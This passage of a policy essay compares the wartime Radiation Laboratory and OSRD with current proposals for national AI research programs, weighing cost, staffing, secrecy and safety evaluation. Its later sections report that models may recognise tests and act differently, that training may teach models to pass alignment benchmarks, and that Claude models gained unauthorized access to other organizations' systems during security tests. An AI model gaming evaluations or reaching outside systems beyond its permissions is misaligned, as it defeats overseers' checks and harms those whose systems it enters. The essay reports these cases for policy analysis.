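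A third plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, is much more modest. The federation, a science-policy group, wants the Department of Commerce to sponsor a laboratory that would test AI models, develop standards, look for security flaws and advise on export controls. Most of this work can use models that companies have already trained, so the laboratory wouldn't need a frontier company's budget. A pilot version would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million a year.

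The laboratory would be a federally funded research and development center, which an outside organization manages for a government agency over the long term. The main attraction of this arrangement is that a center can pay more than the civil service. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for nearly all government workers, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. A center can also offer the freedom to publish, which the federation thinks would attract researchers who are tired of proprietary work.

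Of the three plans, the Federation of American Scientists' is the closest to the Rad Lab. Its examples include the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages for NASA. MIT Lincoln Laboratory is a center of the same type and, by its own account, took much of its organization, its project management and many of its first employees directly from the Rad Lab. "Directly" is somewhat overstated, given the gap of about six years between the two. The federation also cites expert advice that a sponsor should set "the what" and leave "the how" to the laboratory, which was the principle of the wartime research contract. However, recent centers have taken about 18 months to establish after the first announcement, while the Rad Lab held its first general meeting 26 days after four men proposed MIT as the site.

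In *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, published in the Hamiltonian Journal, Benson Pham argues that Genesis lacks a way to bring in private industry. He proposes a National AGI Consortium to speed up energy permits and grid connections, share computing power, and fund research that no single firm would pay for, such as methods for evaluating and aligning AI systems. The consortium would be barred from developing its own AGI products. His three models are the War Production Board, which put industrial executives in charge of wartime manufacturing; SEMATECH, a consortium of fourteen chipmakers that split a budget of $200 million a year with the Defense Department from 1987; and the defense research agency DARPA, which has no laboratories and gives its program managers fixed terms.

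| | Who leads | Who pays | Who does the work | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad Lab | Civilian committee under Bush | NDRC, then OSRD | MIT's staff | Government took title to patents |
| Manhattan Project | US Army | US Army | University and industrial contractors | Government |
| Commission's AGI program | Not named | Congress | AI, cloud and data-center companies | Not stated |
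| Genesis Mission | Department of Energy | Congress, through agency budgets | National laboratories, companies, universities | Energy secretary to set the rules |
| National AI Laboratory | Department of Commerce, through an outside manager | Congress | The laboratory's own staff | Not stated |
| National AGI Consortium | Board with a private-sector majority | Government and member firms | Firms and research institutions | Not stated |

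The last column is surprisingly empty, given how much the patent terms mattered at the Rad Lab.

### Bush's name and the radar laboratory's absence

None of these plans takes the Rad Lab or the OSRD as its model. The Trump administration does invoke Bush, but mainly for what he wrote as the war was ending. In March 2025 Trump sent Kratsios a letter modelled on Roosevelt's letter asking Bush how to organize science in peacetime. Kratsios replied in July 2026 with a report built around Bush's answer, *Science: The Endless Frontier* (1945), which argued for federal funding of basic research.

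Kratsios borrows Bush's principle that the government should pay for valuable research that private investors neglect. He mentions radar and penicillin as wartime successes that had shown Bush what science could do. He also praises how the government coordinated medical schools, universities and drug companies to develop penicillin, which was OSRD work. But he rejects the "linear model" associated with Bush's report, in which basic research leads to applied research and then to products. He argues that modern discovery goes back and forth between science and engineering.

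The Rad Lab's project engineers and component groups already worked like that in 1942, so Bush's wartime organization would have supported Kratsios's argument better than the peacetime report does. Some of Kratsios's recommendations also resemble that wartime organization. He favours "focused research organizations", temporary nonprofits that hire full-time scientists and engineers to remove one bottleneck and then close. He also describes X-Labs, a National Science Foundation program that will fund independent teams with money tied to milestones. The Rad Lab was far larger, but it also recruited for a fixed purpose and shut down when that purpose was gone.

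Writers on individual AI companies have looked to laboratories other than the wartime ones. In *Lessons from history’s greatest R&D labs*, Eric Gilliam advised Answer.AI, a small company that had raised $10 million to find practical uses for existing models, by comparing it with Thomas Edison's laboratory at Menlo Park and the early General Electric laboratory. Edison put nearly everyone on one complete lighting system and tested every part, down to the insulation on the buried cables, while General Electric ran many separate projects to improve lighting. The choice between them is much like the one between the bomb project and the Rad Lab. Gilliam thought a small laboratory could combine the two approaches by giving one team the single big system and leaving the others to explore.

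The comparison would also fit AI safety research. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) calls for the US government to back research on tools for pacing AI development. Nobody can yet fully specify such tools, and the NDRC used research contracts for that kind of problem.

### Objections to the bomb analogy

Chessen, a former American diplomat, and Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, prefer the Apollo program to the Manhattan Project as a model. They object that the Manhattan Project was secret, military and devoted to a single use, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology whose benefits depend on how widely people adopt it, which in turn depends on trust. They cite nuclear power as a warning, because by their count it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet people still associate it with the bomb. They want an open, civilian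 program whose work would include education, health care, energy supply, safety research and diplomacy with China.

Apollo is an odd model for a program that broad, because it also had one goal, one agency in charge and a rival to beat. Chessen and Martell use it mainly as an example of civilian control and openness. The Rad Lab was under civilian control too, and the complaint about a single use doesn't apply to it. But it was no more open than Los Alamos, and even its name was a decoy. Chessen and Martell's program would also keep secrets, because they expect that the most expensive models will need protection from theft.

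They also doubt that the United States would win such a race. Frontier AI needs data centers and power stations, and China is very good at building both. It planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035, and they say China's annual growth in power generation is five times the American figure. This objection to competing through construction would apply equally to a civilian laboratory if its results depended on having the most computing power. It has less force against a program whose main expense is people, as the Rad Lab's was.

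Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke the rivals it was meant to outpace. A government that believed another country was about to gain a monopoly on superintelligence would have strong reason to sabotage the project, through cyberattacks or even by striking its data centers, which are too large to hide. Supporters of a national effort reply that the race is under way regardless. Pham, for instance, points out that China has had state policies for AI since 2017. That may be true, but an openly declared bid for a monopoly still gives a rival more reason for sabotage than ordinary competition does. The objection depends on the project's aim, so a Rad Lab seeking the same monopoly would be just as provocative, while a few hundred Genesis projects on materials and fusion probably would not be.

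Gibbons compares control over AI models with control over nuclear weapons. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide more or less alone to release a powerful model. She finds the comparison useful only up to that point, because a launch does its damage directly, whereas the harm from a model comes later, through whoever misuses it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. Wartime radar had no equivalent either. The Rad Lab's users were Allied forces under military command, and it never had to consider what a stranger might do with one of its sets.

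In the Hamiltonian Journal, Pham warns that companies may capture a public program like the one he proposes for their own benefit. He answers that independent audits, competitive bidding and a vote in Congress every five years would limit the danger, and that doing nothing would be riskier. This objection is the most awkward one for the Rad Lab, whose suppliers sat from the start on the committee that oversaw it. Alfred Loomis could overrule the industry members who opposed crash production, but they might well have won on a board with the private-sector majority that Pham proposes.

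## Would the laboratory's way of working suit AI research?

Gross and Sampat end their study of the OSRD by urging caution about using it as a model for every crisis. They wrote in 2020, when politicians were calling for a Manhattan Project against the coronavirus. They did not discuss AI, so applying their analysis to AI research is an inference.

They identify six choices that any crash research program has to make: which problems to work on, whom to hire, how to pay them, how to make participation worthwhile, how to coordinate the work, and how to get the results into use. The OSRD made these choices differently for different problems. It concentrated its radar money in one new laboratory because the military needed whole systems. To find a malaria drug, it supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds, many of them from companies that never signed a contract. For natural penicillin, it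 funded little of the research and mostly passed information between drug companies that were spending their own money.

Gross and Sampat also list conditions that helped. The American economy was working at full strength, and the agency's research began almost 18 months before Pearl Harbor. Much of the basic science already existed. The research community was small enough that Bush and his colleagues could easily find the best people, and the budget was effectively unlimited. They think the approach works best when the government is the final buyer, controls how people use the results, and can say clearly what it needs. It may not be enough when the users are many and varied, as with climate change. They can't say which features were essential because there is no war without the OSRD to compare against. Most of the evidence also comes from people who were involved.

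### Who employs the experts

In the summer of 1940, the NDRC surveyed universities' laboratories and staff. By October 1941, OSRD research involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists, as measured by the directory *American Men of Science*. Most of the physicists came from universities, so the government could reach them by paying universities. Ten universities received 61.5 percent of the OSRD's research spending, while the ten largest industrial contractors received 12.5 percent.

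In 2026 most leading AI researchers work for companies, which also control the compute. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a list of complaints about the AI company Anthropic by a critic, Nathan Calvin. The list includes $500 billion of computing deals and an in-house chip team, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls ordinary business. It also includes the claim that Claude, Anthropic's own model, now "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks. If that figure is even roughly right, a government laboratory could hire away a company's researchers and still leave behind a good part of its research capacity.

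The OSRD had trouble with companies too. Several refused to sign the NDRC's first contracts, which let the government decide who would own any inventions. According to Gross and Sampat, they objected to taking their best people off their own projects, working at cost, and perhaps seeing competitors receive licences to the results. The NDRC gave in and let most industrial contractors keep their patents. An AI company would have more reason to object, because the government would be asking for its main product.

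The government could leave the experts where they are and contract with their employers, as the OSRD often did. That would solve the problem of access but give up much of what made the Rad Lab distinctive, which was hundreds of scientists from rival institutions working together in one place.

War also made recruitment easier. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a leading OSRD administrator, later wrote that "human beings outdo themselves when their friends and relatives are facing battle." AI researchers have no such war, but some feel urgency. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a number of researchers and industry leaders think the risk of losing control of AI is serious enough to justify slowing development soon. These people would presumably join a safety program more readily than an AI race.

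### Who buys the results

The armed services bought the Rad Lab's equipment, trained the operators and decided where the sets went. Gross and Sampat think having the military as the main user made it easier to change established practices to suit new technology.

AI companies have more than a billion users between them. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that, according to OpenAI's president, the company now gets most of its revenue from business customers. The government is one customer among many, and no official could write a requirement that covered what all the others want.

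The Rad Lab often had to persuade the armed services that they needed a new radar set, so the contrast with 1940 is less sharp than it looks. A government can also create a market by buying early. The US government was the main wartime customer for penicillin, and Gross and Sampat report that the cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than a dollar as production grew. But unlike AI companies, penicillin makers were reluctant to invest at first.

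### What it costs

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). That implies costs of about $20.9 billion, excluding another $2.6 billion in stock awards reported in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

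MIT's $106.8 million in wartime research contracts, nearly all of it for the Rad Lab, is worth about $1.5 billion in 2025 dollars. OpenAI spent about 14 times as much in three months as the laboratory did in five years.

This comparison overstates the difference in research spending. OpenAI's costs include sales, administration and serving users, while the Rad Lab spent most of its money on research and development. The armed services paid separately for mass production. The totals don't separate out OpenAI's research spending, but even if research was only a quarter of its costs, the company spent more than three times the laboratory's lifetime budget on research in three months.

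The American economy is also about ten times larger than it was during the war, adjusted for inflation. The Rad Lab used about 0.01 percent of national output between 1941 and 1945. OpenAI's costs equal about 0.26 percent of American output, which is roughly $8 trillion a quarter. That share is more than twenty times the laboratory's average and closer to the 0.4 percent a year that Chessen and Martell estimate for the Manhattan Project.

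A government could afford to fund AI research on this scale. The OSRD spent ten to a hundred times what the whole government had previously invested in science, according to Gross and Sampat. But matching OpenAI would cost about $84 billion a year, and it isn't obvious what the public would get beyond another OpenAI. The OSRD paid for work that companies weren't already doing on a comparable scale. Anthropic's customers already come close to covering its costs. Dina reports that it had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter.

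### What researchers already know

Physicists understood how radio waves travel and reflect long before the Rad Lab opened. The OSRD mostly relied on existing basic science because it had no time for basic research. The laboratory could also test whether its equipment worked, for example by counting the towed targets that radar-directed guns hit. Performance in combat was harder to measure, as the poor results of bombing through cloud showed.

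AI developers also have visible tests of what their models can do, but the tests become too easy as models improve. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, so they no longer separate strong models from stronger ones.

Safety is much harder to test. Cotra writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a model is safe or its training has taught it to score well. Unlike radar sets, AI models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

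The best recent evidence on how far anyone can vouch for a leading model comes from METR, which independently evaluates AI systems. In its August report, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, though only as a best guess, and mainly because the models weren't capable enough rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

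The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. A conclusion that rests on models' limited capabilities also gets weaker as models improve. In November, METR again found the risk from the July models low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

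The OSRD sometimes went ahead even when the science was unsettled. In May 1942 it was supporting five ways of making material for an atomic bomb, because nobody knew which would work at scale. Gross and Sampat argue that backing rival approaches makes sense in a crisis, when a solution is worth far more than the money wasted on failures. AI safety research could do the same, although safety researchers don't yet have a measure comparable to the amount of uranium or plutonium each method produced.

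### Secrecy and sharing

The Rad Lab was secret, but it shared a great deal with manufacturers and British laboratories. Representatives of the American radar laboratories and the armed services met every month to share inventions they planned to patent. But OSRD divisions told each other only what the work required. In 1942 the OSRD moved research on jamming enemy radar to a separate laboratory at Harvard, partly because that work needed different security.

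AI companies keep secrets mainly from one another. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

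Access improved in one respect in October 2026, when Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). This resembles the liaison offices at the Rad Lab, although the officers there came to explain what they needed and METR's staff come to check for danger. There is also some sharing with allies, since the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests Anthropic's models.

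The OSRD's closest precedent for working with rival companies that have secrets is probably its synthetic penicillin program. According to Gross and Sampat, it signed contracts, many of them unfunded, with nine firms, mainly so that the firms could exchange information. Each firm sent monthly reports, which the OSRD could share with the others. The firms could patent their inventions with Bush's approval, but had to license them to the government and the other contractors for a reasonable fee. The program did not produce a usable drug during the war, partly because the chemistry was harder than expected and the British and American efforts shared information poorly.

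### The risk of going fast

A radar set could fail or be captured, but it could not break into someone else's equipment, as AI models have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic did not find one case from January 2026 until August, because an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

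The mistake was human, and Anthropic had blamed the configuration rather than the models' goals in a letter to Congress. According to Mowshowitz, the company later retreated from that letter. Whichever explanation is right, a model acted on real systems without its developer's knowledge, and a faulty radar on an MIT roof could not have done anything similar.

This changes the case for speed. Crash programs accept waste to finish sooner, and for radar the waste was mainly money. Haste did more harm elsewhere in the OSRD, whose medical researchers ran experiments on prisoners that were ethically questionable even then. Nobody at the Rad Lab had a reason to slow down in 1941, but a rushed AI program could produce a system its developers can't control. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

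### Three possible aims

Gross and Sampat's conditions suggest that the laboratory's way of working would suit some kinds of AI research better than others. The judgements in this section are inferences from those conditions, and neither Gross and Sampat nor METR has made them.

Adapting existing models for military use is the AI work that most closely matches the Radiation Laboratory's. The government is the buyer, the services can explain the problem, and officers can test the result in exercises before anyone relies on it. A new laboratory would save money by not training its own frontier model. It would also benefit from systems groups and engineers who follow equipment into the field. The main weakness is that it would depend on models it doesn't own. Amodei counts Anthropic's clash with the Department of War among the decisions that hurt the company commercially, so the government can't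 assume that every supplier will accept its terms.

The case for a Rad Lab that builds stronger models is much weaker. Companies already employ the experts, own the compute and have the customers, and a public laboratory would need tens of billions of dollars a year to keep up. Developers can measure progress in capabilities, as the Rad Lab could with radar. But a crash program mainly offers speed, and here speed adds to the danger. Supporters could reply that a government laboratory might be more careful than competing companies, or that it could replace the race between them. That would be an argument for public control of AI, which would need legal powers over the companies that the Rad Lab never had over Bell or General Electric.

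Safety and evaluation research would partly suit the laboratory's way of working. No single company captures the full benefit of better safety tests, so the government has a good reason to pay for them, and it could use them itself when buying or regulating AI. The work also suits a contract that names a problem and leaves the method open. But the science isn't ready the way radar physics was, and a laboratory that had to deliver finished tests on a wartime schedule might produce ones that models learn to pass without becoming safer. Rabi's group at Columbia, which avoided equipment projects, may be a better guide than the main laboratory's production work. The researchers would also need access to the strongest models and to the evidence that companies now redact, neither of which a research contract with a university can provide.
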